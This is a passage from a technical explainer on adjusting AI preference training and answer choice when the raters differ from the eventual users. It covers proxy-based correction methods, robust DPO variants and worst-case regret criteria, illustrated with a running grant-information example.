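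A second feature of the requests can expose this mistake. Suppose that 30% of low-income and 10% of high-income students mention a part-time job. Then 20% of users would mention one if the low-income share were 50%, but only 14% would if it were 20%. If the two features imply different low-income shares, the relation between income and at least one of them has changed.

### Weak proxies

Mentioning money is a *proxy* for income, a recorded variable that carries information about an unrecorded context. Suppose it were a much weaker proxy, with 35% of low-income students and 30% of high-income students mentioning money. If half of the users had low incomes, 32.5% of users would mention it. A developer who measured 34.5% instead would calculate a low-income share of

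(34.5 − 30)/(35 − 30) = 90%.

A two-point measurement error has become a 40-point error in the estimated share. With the stronger proxy, the same measurement error would change the estimate by only four points, because the groups differ by 50 points instead of five.

Weak proxies therefore require far more data. To estimate a low-income share of 50% with a standard error of five points, the developer needs about 360 requests with the strong proxy and 35,000 with the weak one. This fits the error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove, in which the squared error grows with the inverse square of a measure of how well the classifier separates the groups.

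Even 35,000 requests are enough only if the developer knows the two groups' rates exactly. With 200 low-income raters, the standard error of the 35% figure is 3.4 points, which is most of the difference between the groups' rates. Collecting more requests from users would not reduce this error.

An anonymous survey may be a better use of effort. If just 100 randomly chosen users report their income group truthfully, the standard error of the low-income share is five percentage points. A rise in fees would not affect the survey, though its result would depend on who agreed to answer.

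### When nobody's context is known

If the rating data don't contain the context either, the developer can't calculate how each group rates answers or how often it sends each request. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the adjustment is still possible if the rating data include two more variables, a proxy *v* for the context and a *mediating concept* *m*, which carries all of the input's influence on the outcome within each context. In their medical example, the input is a patient's raw health record, the outcome is a diagnosis, and the concept is a physician's summary of the record. The hidden context might be income, with the patient's home region as its proxy.

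For discrete data, their proof requires the following:

- Only the mix of contexts changes. Everything else stays the same within each context.
- Within a context, the proxy has no connection with the input, the concept or the outcome.
- Within a context, the input affects the outcome only through the concept.
- There is a limited number of contexts, and the input and the proxy each have at least that many possible values.
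- There is overlap between the original data and deployment.
- The contexts differ enough in their inputs, proxies and outcomes for the equations to have a single solution.

The hardest step is finding out how the proxy varies with a context missing from the data. In an invented example, we consider only the raters for whom the concept has one particular value, and suppose they have these characteristics.

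| | Low-income raters (20%) | High-income raters (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention money (x) | 60% | 10% |
| Live in a poor area (v) | 70% | 20% |
| Rate the answer highly (y) | 90% | 30% |

The developer can't see this table because it has no record of income. It can observe only how often these characteristics occur, alone and together, among all the raters. It arranges the frequencies in two matrices, with semicolons separating the rows:

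A = [1, P(v); P(x), P(x,v)] = [1, 0.30; 0.20, 0.10]

B = [P(y), P(y,v); P(x,y), P(x,v,y)] = [0.42, 0.174; 0.132, 0.0804]

Both matrices are sums of one part for each income group. The only difference is that B multiplies each group's part by the share of that group who rate the answer highly. Calculating A⁻¹B cancels what the two have in common:

A⁻¹B = [0.06, −0.168; 1.2, 1.14].

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.9 and 0.3, the two groups' rates of high ratings. Its left eigenvectors, the row vectors that the matrix only rescales, are (1, 0.7) and (1, 0.2). Their second entries are the proportions of each group that live in a poor area. If both groups gave the answer high ratings at the same rate, the eigenvalues would be equal and the method could not separate the groups.

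The whole algorithm has six steps:

1. Form A and B from the rating data.
2. Use the eigenvectors of A⁻¹B to find how often each proxy value occurs in each context.
3. Combine this with the observed relation between inputs and proxies to find P(z | x).
4. Compare the inputs in the rating data with those in deployment to find the weights Q(z)/P(z).
5. Calculate P(y | x,z), the ratings for each input and context.
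6. Put these quantities into the adjustment formula.

The algorithm doesn't identify which group has low incomes. This doesn't matter, because the formula sums over all the contexts and gives the same result however they are labeled.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data in which one context's share rose from 10% to 90%. When inputs were sorted into two categories, the algorithm reduced the typical error in the predicted probabilities from 0.194 to 0.056. For continuous inputs, they used a neural network based on the same assumptions. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

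| Method | Score after the shift |
|---|---|
| Weighting by input alone | 0.327 |
| No correction | 0.686 |
| Proxy and concept, context unrecorded | 0.813 |
| Context recorded in the original data | 0.917 |
| Model trained on labelled data from the new mix | 0.919 |

The proxy and the concept together recovered a little over half of the lost performance. Recording the context in the original data recovered almost all of it, without any labels or contexts from the new population. A version of the eigenvector method for continuous data did worse than no correction when the proxy was very noisy.

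### Later methods with fewer requirements

In *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) look for a *bridge function* instead of reconstructing the context. This function assigns a number to each proxy value so that the average of these numbers equals the average outcome in every population.

Suppose that the developer has two panels of raters and knows where they live but not their incomes. In one panel, 30% live in poor areas and the mean advantage of the grant information is −0.2. In the other, the figures are 25% and −0.6. If the bridge function is h₁ for people in poor areas and h₀ for everyone else, then

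0.30 · h₁ + 0.70 · h₀ = −0.2

0.25 · h₁ + 0.75 · h₀ = −0.6,

which gives h₁ = 5.4 and h₀ = −2.6. If 45% of users live in poor areas, the mean among users is 0.45 × 5.4 − 0.55 × 2.6 = +1.0. This is the correct answer for a low-income share of 50%, if 70% of low-income and 20% of high-income students live in poor areas. The values 5.4 and −2.6 are not the average preferences of people in each type of area. They are larger because they compensate for how imperfectly area indicates income.

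The method needs data on the proxy for both raters and users, along with either data on the mediating concept for both groups or labels from several populations with different mixes of contexts. If several populations are used, the proof requires at least as many populations as contexts, and the populations should differ substantially. In the example, the two panels are so similar that an error of 0.1 in the first panel's mean would change the estimate for users by 0.4.

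In simulations with three source populations, the bridge method always beat training on the pooled data, but its lead varied from 0.01 to 0.08 on the same 0-to-1 scale as above. Tsai and colleagues also tried it on real chest X-rays, which they resampled to change how a medical finding was related to the patient's sex. The method recovered much of the lost performance when it used patients' ages as the proxy and the radiologists' reports as the concept. With two source populations instead of the concept, it did no better than similar models without correction.

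The method in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) requires only one proxy in the training data and no concept, but some inputs must almost reveal each context. If the most revealing input for every context identifies it with probability at least η, the error is at most a multiple of (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This expression is 0.01 when η is 99%, but 2 when η is 60%, the value for low-income students in the grant example. A bound of 2 is uninformative because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. On US census data, where a hidden group grew from 5% to 95%, the method predicted employment correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for an uncorrected model.

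A proxy may also be unable to distinguish some contexts at all. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correction can still be possible. The source populations must contain sufficiently different mixes of the contexts that the proxy *can* distinguish, and these distinctions must account for the differences in outcome. The paper's method chooses which proxy values to collect and uses a few labels from the new population. It usually had lower errors than earlier methods, but the contexts, proxies and outcomes in all five tests were fully or partly artificial.

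### Whether ratings meet the conditions

Ratings of AI systems will seldom meet these conditions exactly. A student's home area may indicate income, but it also directly affects which colleges the student asks about. The time of a rating may indicate how tired the rater was, but people who choose to work at night may also differ from other raters in other ways. Rahiminasab and colleagues note that proxies from human experts are often noisy or weak because they are expensive to collect.

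A suitable concept is even harder to find. Perhaps the best candidate is a set of detailed scores that raters give for an answer's relevance, accuracy and tone before they score it overall. But these scores would have to capture everything about the request that affects the overall score. Raters who like an answer may also score it higher on every criterion, and then the overall judgment influences the concept instead of the other way round.

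The assumption that there are only a few distinct contexts is most realistic for cases such as two sets of labelling instructions, which a developer can record. It is less realistic for income, mood and values, which vary by degrees. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions usually can't be tested, because nobody observes the context. It is usually better to record the context for the raters, or at least for a random subset of them, and use a proxy only for the users.

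### Population shares from anonymous comparisons

Some developers have only anonymous comparisons between answers. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigate what developers can infer from such data about the mix of raters. They group raters by favourite answer, not by a characteristic such as income, and assume that each rater can rank all the answers.

Even unlimited comparisons may not determine the groups' shares. Kim and colleagues give an example with three answers, A, B and C, and two possible populations:

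- One third rank them A, B, C; one third B, A, C; and one third C, A, B.
- Two thirds rank them A, B, C, and one third C, B, A.

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. But a third of the people in one population like B best, while nobody in the other does.

The comparisons do limit the possible shares. Everyone whose favourite is answer i prefers it to each of the others, so their share w_i can't exceed the answer's worst result:

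w_i ≤ u_i, where u_i is the smallest value of p(i,b) over all other answers b.

In the example, the upper bounds are 2/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/3 for C. Because the shares must add up to 1, A's share is also at least 1/3. The bounds can be loose when there are many answers. In a test with 20 films, the upper bounds averaged 0.19, whereas the true shares of 20 groups must average 0.05.

Kim and colleagues use the bounds for what they call *population-proportional alignment*. The system chooses answer i with probability u_i/Σ_j u_j, which in the example is 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. Because u_i is at least w_i, each answer's probability is at least its group's share divided by Σ_j u_j. The bounds sum to 4/3 here, so every group's favourite gets a probability of at least three quarters of the group's share, whatever the real population is. The developer can calculate this guarantee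 from the comparisons alone. No method that uses only comparisons can guarantee more than a fraction 2/M of each group's share for every possible population, where M is the number of answers.

The method also limits the benefit of lying. A group with share w can't raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences, so a group with a 20% share can't raise it above 60%.

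Representing every group in this way reduces how often the system gives the majority's choice. In the film test, the method's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for always recommending the film with the highest Borda score. But the method gave every film a probability of at least about half its proportional share, whereas choosing by Borda score gave all the probability to one film. This advantage was sometimes small for language models. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one on simulated preferences for simple or expert answers, the smaller ratio of probability to share was 0.14 with their method and 0.13 with DPO.

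This method alone does not correct a mismatch, because it bounds the shares among raters. The grant example has only two answers, so the comparisons determine the shares exactly. The assistant would include the information 20% of the time. Comparisons from a random sample of users would raise this to 50%. The average score would then be 5.5, since half of the low-income students would miss the information and half of the high-income students would receive it. Always including it would give an average of 6, which comparisons alone can't show.

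## Choosing when the deployment mix is unknown

Sometimes a developer has to choose before knowing who the users will be. The assistant may not have launched yet, or its users may change faster than anyone can survey them. The developer can list the mixes of users that seem plausible and look for an option that does reasonably well under all of them.

### How large a mismatch would reverse the choice

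It makes sense to start with a sensitivity analysis, which may show that the choice is safe anyway. Suppose that each context's share in deployment differs from its share in the ratings by at most a factor of Γ (gamma):

1/Γ ≤ Q(z)/P(z) ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, the two mixes are the same. In the invented grant example, low-income students gave 20% of the ratings, so for any Γ up to 4 their share of users is between 20%/Γ and 20% × Γ.

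| Γ | Low-income share of users | Mean advantage of the grant information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −0.2 |
| 1.25 | 16% to 25% | −0.36 to 0 |
| 1.5 | 13% to 30% | −0.47 to +0.2 |
| 2.5 | 8% to 50% | −0.68 to +1.0 |

Omitting the information is best until Γ reaches 1.25, when the low-income share can reach the 25% threshold. Beyond that, the ratings alone can't show which choice is best. The actual mismatch in the example is a factor of 2.5, twice the value at which the choice becomes uncertain.

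The developer can do this analysis without knowing anyone's income, as long as each rater scored both answers. They sort the raters by how much they prefer the answer with the information. To find the highest possible mean, they give a weight of Γ to the fraction 1/(Γ + 1) who like it most and a weight of 1/Γ to everyone else. These weights average 1. At Γ = 1.5, the top 40% of raters get a weight of 1.5. Half of them are low-income students with a difference of +3, and the rest have a difference of −1, so the mean is

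0.2 × 1.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1.5 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.667 × 1 = +0.2,

as in the table. Giving the larger weights to the raters who like the information least produces the lower limit of −0.47.

### Worst-case utility and worst-case regret

When the best option differs across the plausible mixes, it may help to look for another option. Suppose the assistant could add a short link to a page about the grant. Low-income students would score this answer 7 and high-income students 4.8. The developer thinks the low-income share will be between 10% and 60%.

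| Option | Mean at 10% | Mean at 60% | Worst-case utility | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the information | 4.4 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 0.62 |
| Omit it | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.40 |
| Add a link | 5.02 | 6.12 | 5.02 | 0.28 |

The worst-case utility is the lowest mean an option could have within the range. The worst-case regret is the most it could lose compared with the best option for the actual mix. Both worst cases occur at an end of the range, because the means change linearly with the share. The link is the better option on both criteria. If the low-income share turns out to be 50%, the link scores 5.9 and the full information scores 6, so the cautious choice gives up 0.1 points per student.

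Without the link, the two criteria would lead to different choices. Omitting the information has the better worst-case utility, 5 compared with 4.4. But it could lose 1.4 points per student, while including the information could lose at most 0.6.

Worst-case utility also depends heavily on the most extreme mix in the range. If the developer lowered the bottom of the range from 10% to 5%, the link's worst-case utility would fall to 4.91 and omitting the information would rank first. By omitting it, the developer would give up as much as 1.12 points at the top of the range to avoid losing 0.09 at the bottom. The link would still have by far the lowest worst-case regret. Lei and colleagues mention a long-standing criticism that worst-case utility concentrates on situations in which every option does badly. Regret is usually the better criterion for choosing between answers, though worst-case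 utility makes sense when a low outcome would be a disaster.

### Limiting only the unexplained mismatch

A developer often knows part of the mismatch. For example, they may know how many raters and users come from rural areas but not how many in each area have low incomes. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, which they revised in June 2026, limit only the part of the mismatch that recorded characteristics don't explain. Let x be a person's recorded characteristics and y the outcome, such as their rating, and let S = 1 mean that the person is in the data. Under *conditional Γ-biased sampling*,

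1/Γ ≤ Pr(S = 1 | x,y) / Pr(S = 1 | x) ≤ Γ

for every x and y. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with a particular outcome can be at most Γ times as likely as average to enter the data, and at least 1/Γ times as likely. The chance of entering the data can depend on x itself in any way, as long as the data contain people with every x found in the target population. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as limiting Q(y | x)/P(y | x) to the range from 1/Γ to Γ.

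A conditional limit allows a smaller Γ than a limit on the whole mismatch. Suppose rural students are half as likely as the average student to rate answers, and low-income students are two thirds as likely as the average student in their region. A rural low-income student is then one third as likely as the average student to rate answers. A limit on the whole mismatch needs Γ = 3, but a limit conditional on region needs only Γ = 1.5, and ordinary weights can correct for region.

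The unconditional method, which limits the mismatch as a whole, can also leave some predictions unchanged when they should be more cautious. In an example from the paper, outcomes are +4 or −4 in the first group and +10 or −10 in the second, which supplies three quarters of the data. Two thirds of the recorded outcomes are positive in each group, so the ordinary predictions are 1.33 and 3.33. If positive outcomes might be overrepresented, both predictions should move towards zero, and at Γ = 1.5 the conditional method predicts 0 for both. Because the largest errors are all in the second group, the unconditional method lowers only that group's prediction, from 3.33 to 1.0, which puts it below the first group's.

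To train a model under the conditional limit, Sahoo and colleagues add a cutoff α(x) and minimise the average of

L/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) · α(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ) · max(L − α(x), 0),

where L is the ordinary loss. Losses above the cutoff count Γ times and losses below it count 1/Γ times, as in the sensitivity analysis. The middle term stops the cutoff from rising so far that no loss exceeds it. At the minimum, a fraction 1/(Γ + 1) of the losses for each x lie above the cutoff. One neural network learns the predictions and a second learns the cutoffs. A flexible model doesn't need to know how common each x is in the target population, but a restricted one, such as a linear model, needs weights for that as well.

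The main test used two US health surveys from 2021. The online Household Pulse Survey had 1.1 million responses but a response rate of only 2% to 10%, and earlier research had found its estimated rates of anxiety and depression implausibly high. The telephone survey had about 424,000 responses and a response rate of 44%. Sahoo and colleagues trained models on the online survey to predict a mental health score from 44 characteristics of people and their states, then tested them on the telephone survey. As Γ rose, predictions improved for the telephone survey and got worse for the online survey. The conditional method did better than the unconditional one at every Γ tested, for both linear models and neural networks.

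When Γ became too large, predictions for the telephone survey also got worse. The researchers could see this because they had outcomes from the target population, which a developer facing an unknown mix lacks. These outcomes were partly estimated, since the telephone survey asked a different question about mental health and its answers had to be converted with a formula.

### Robust predictions and robust choices

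A prediction that is safe from large errors can still lead to a risky choice. Take the grant example again with Γ = 1.5, so that the low-income share lies between 13% and 30%. Consider the prediction c for the answer with the information. As long as c is below 6, the errors are larger for low-income students, who score it 8, than for high-income students, who score it 4. The worst case for squared error is therefore a low-income share of 30%, and the best prediction for that case is

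0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2.

This is above 5, so a system that picked the higher prediction would include the information. But including it could give a mean as low as 4.53, whereas omitting it always gives 5. Including it also has the higher worst-case regret, 0.47 against 0.2. The system would be right if the low-income share were really 50%, but it would make the same choice if the share were 15%.

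Lei and colleagues apply the same sampling limit directly to the choice of whether to give each person a treatment. With two options and a possible advantage between a lower limit l and an upper limit h, the sign of the midpoint, (l + h)/2, determines which option has the smaller worst-case regret. In the grant example, the midpoint is −0.13 at Γ = 1.5, changes sign at Γ = 2, and is +0.16 at Γ = 2.5. Maximising worst-case utility would mean omitting the information at every Γ.

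They also consider the worst-case gain over an existing policy. Under this criterion, a developer keeps the existing policy unless another is certain to be at least as good. If the low-income share were between 10% and 60%, a developer who currently omits the information would switch to the link, which gains at least 0.02 points. A developer who currently includes it would continue to, because switching to the link could lose 0.28 points.

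The existing policy can matter more than the data. Lei and colleagues used a Michigan experiment in which, before the 2006 primary, some people received a letter showing whether they and their neighbours had voted in the past. People who had voted in 2004 made up 67% of the training data but 18% of the target population.

| Criterion | Share who would get the letter | Turnout in the target population |
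|---|---|---|
| No protection against a mismatch | 66% | 31.1% |
| Worst-case utility, Γ = 1.2 | 100% | 33.8% |
| Worst-case gain over sending no letters, Γ = 1.2 | 25% | 27.8% |
| Worst-case gain over sending no letters, Γ = 1.5 | 0% | 26.5% |
| Worst-case gain over sending everyone a letter, Γ = 1.2 | 100% | 33.8% |

At Γ = 1.5, the policy sent letters to everyone or to no one, depending only on which the researchers had treated as the status quo. The more cautious policy was also worse here, because the letters raised turnout. A developer should therefore use this criterion only with good reason to favour the existing policy, such as a long record of serving a similar population well.

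### Robust training on comparisons

Several methods for training language models on comparisons minimise the highest DPO loss that a plausible shift could cause. This protects the model's accuracy in predicting people's choices, so the distinction between robust predictions and robust choices matters here too.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method for guarding against any change in the shares of known groups. If any mix is possible, the worst one consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Training therefore repeatedly increases the weights of groups with high losses and updates the model using those weights. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. Compared with ordinary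 training, their method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries.

In that test, the prompt named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each one. In the grant example, the group is hidden, so the model learns a single preference for both groups. Let m be its learned preference for including the information, relative to its preference before training. If students always choose the answer they would score higher, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) for low-income students and log(1 + e^m) for high-income students. Minimizing the larger of these losses gives m = 0, whatever the groups' shares, so the trained model would favour the information exactly as much as it did before training.

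*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods that don't require group labels. Both guard against any sufficiently small change in the whole distribution of requests, answers and preferences. KLDPO gives comparison i a weight proportional to e^(L_i/τ), where L_i is its loss and a smaller τ means more protection. WDPO adds a penalty if small changes to the data would change the loss sharply.

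Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually changed the test preferences to reward anger. This shift resembles a change in how much two labelling criteria count. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training ones but got much worse as they moved away, while both robust versions stayed stable. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on general benchmarks. KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from 62% to 75% and the mathematics score from 3% to 22%, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 44% to 36%.

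Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, mainly address changes in the requests. In each small batch of training data, their method moves up to a fraction ρ of the total weight to the comparisons with the highest losses. They trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known correct answers. Average accuracy was 72.3% with ordinary training and 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, a difference no larger than the random variation between runs. It fell to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1.

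A worst case over the whole distribution can give a lot of weight to requests that almost nobody would send. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and guards only against changes in people's preferences between given answers. If a fraction q of raters prefer the first answer, the method considers fractions up to √(ρ·q(1 − q)) above or below q. In the grant example q is 0.2, so with ρ = 0.04 the range is 12% to 28%. The worst case for the model is the fraction closest to 50%, so the model would learn 28%. A larger ρ could raise this to at most 50%, so the method can make a model less sure of the majority's choice but can't reverse it. The method also has no effect on a pair of answers with only one label, unless the developer first replaces the label with a less certain one, such as 95%.

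Kim and colleagues argue that collecting more data reduces uncertainty about the requests and answers but does not remove the noise in people's judgments. This argument is reasonable when the system's users are the same kinds of people who rated it, but weaker when new groups arrive, because they usually bring new requests as well as new preferences.

The more recent *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sets separate limits on how far the group shares can move, how much the requests can change and how many preferences could be reversed. To account for changes in group shares, training increases the weights of groups with high losses, within the limit. For changes in requests, it slightly alters the numerical representation of each request in the direction that most increases the loss. For reversed preferences, it adds a penalty on confident predictions. If up to 5% of preferences could be reversed,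 training no longer rewards the model for being more than 95% sure.

The table gives the accuracy for the worst-served group in tests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small language model.

| Training method | No shift | Group shares | Requests | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| WDPO | 84.1% | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| Group protection only | 77.3% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
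| Request protection only | 83.8% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Preference protection only | 78.3% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| Full method | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.9% |

The full method did best in every column except one, but the separate protections did not work best against the shifts they were designed for. When the group shares changed, group protection raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, while request protection raised it by 4.3. The full method also gained 7.3 points when nothing had shifted. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reduced overfitting, which would help with or without a shift. The groups were clusters of similar texts, and a reward model supplied the preferences, so the experiment did not test a change in the mix of human raters.

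Jian and Yang's results are also a reason to be cautious about the earlier gains on general benchmarks. In their tests, ordinary DPO on Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.4% for following instructions and 19.5% for mathematics, about the same as KLDPO had. Much of KLDPO's advantage could therefore come from an unusually weak baseline, although the training data were different. WDPO clearly beat DPO on Qwen but mostly did worse than DPO when Jian and Yang used Llama 3.2 1B.

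### Objections to worst-case methods

Critics can object that the size of the allowed shift is arbitrary. The ratings contain no information about who is missing, so the right Γ can't be calculated from them. The best setting also varies between benchmarks. When Mandal and colleagues applied their method to DPO, accuracy was highest at ρ = 0.4 on one and at ρ = 0.8 on another.

A developer can partly answer this by finding the Γ at which the choice would change and asking whether a mismatch of that size is plausible. The groups they can measure provide a rough comparison. If rural students are underrepresented by a factor of 2, it would be hard to rule out a factor of 1.25 for low-income students. This method works better for choosing between a few answers than for training a language model, where the decision often doesn't change at a single point and each setting requires a new training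 run.

Protecting against a shift also has drawbacks if the shift never happens. In the health surveys, every improvement for the target population came with worse predictions for the population that supplied the data. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-group objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they suggest a parameter to balance worst-group and average performance. They also say the method has little advantage when the groups are equally large and equally easy to learn. Robust training may also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while the bound for ordinary DPO shrinks with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons for the robust methods and four times as many for DPO, though a better proof might narrow this gap.

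The most serious objection to worst-case methods is that they can give the most influence to the least informative people. Suppose one group chooses answer A over answer B 95% of the time and another group chooses at random. If a model can't tell the groups apart, its loss on the random group is at least log 2, or about 0.69, and it reaches that minimum only by giving A and B equal probability. Its loss on the consistent group is then also 0.69. Any preference for A would raise the loss on the random group above 0.69, so worst-group training keeps the probabilities equal and the model learns nothing from the consistent group.

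A similar problem affects individual comparisons. With KLDPO, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times its weight at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.005, which Xu and colleagues used for their larger models, it would get almost 500 million times the weight. If the loss is high because someone clicked the wrong button, training would concentrate on a mistake.

Using regret removes part of this problem. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve for that group, which is 0.69 for the random group and 0.20 for the consistent one. Minimising the larger of the two regrets gives a model that prefers A 75% of the time. Regret also cancels general harshness, whereas the harshest group usually determines the worst-group utility. But regret doesn't protect against people who exaggerate their preferences, and the lowest achievable loss is hard to estimate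 for a small group.

### Choosing the set of mixes

When there are only a few known groups, a range for each group's share is better than a single abstract limit because people who know the users can check the range. The developer can start with the shares seen in different months, regions or similar products, then widen the range for planned changes such as a new contract with a school district. A range from 0% to 100% is seldom justified, because the worst-case utility of including the information could then depend only on high-income students, even if they were certain to be a minority.

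For unrecorded contexts, the developer can first correct for the recorded characteristics and then apply a limit such as Γ to the remaining shift. Jin and colleagues' experiments at many sites suggested that the size of the recorded shift is only a rough guide to the size of the unexplained shift, so reporting the preferred option at several values of Γ is safer than relying on one.

The worst-case regret also shows whether learning more about the mix is worthwhile. If the low-income share is between 10% and 60%, knowing it exactly would add at most 0.28 points per student when the developer offers the link. If the developer can't offer a link and currently omits the information, knowing the share could add as much as 1.4 points per student, which would easily justify a survey. A survey or estimates from proxies can narrow the range. If a survey of 100 users put the share between 40% and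 60%, the full information would have a worst-case regret of 0.08, compared with 0.28 for the link, so the developer should include it.
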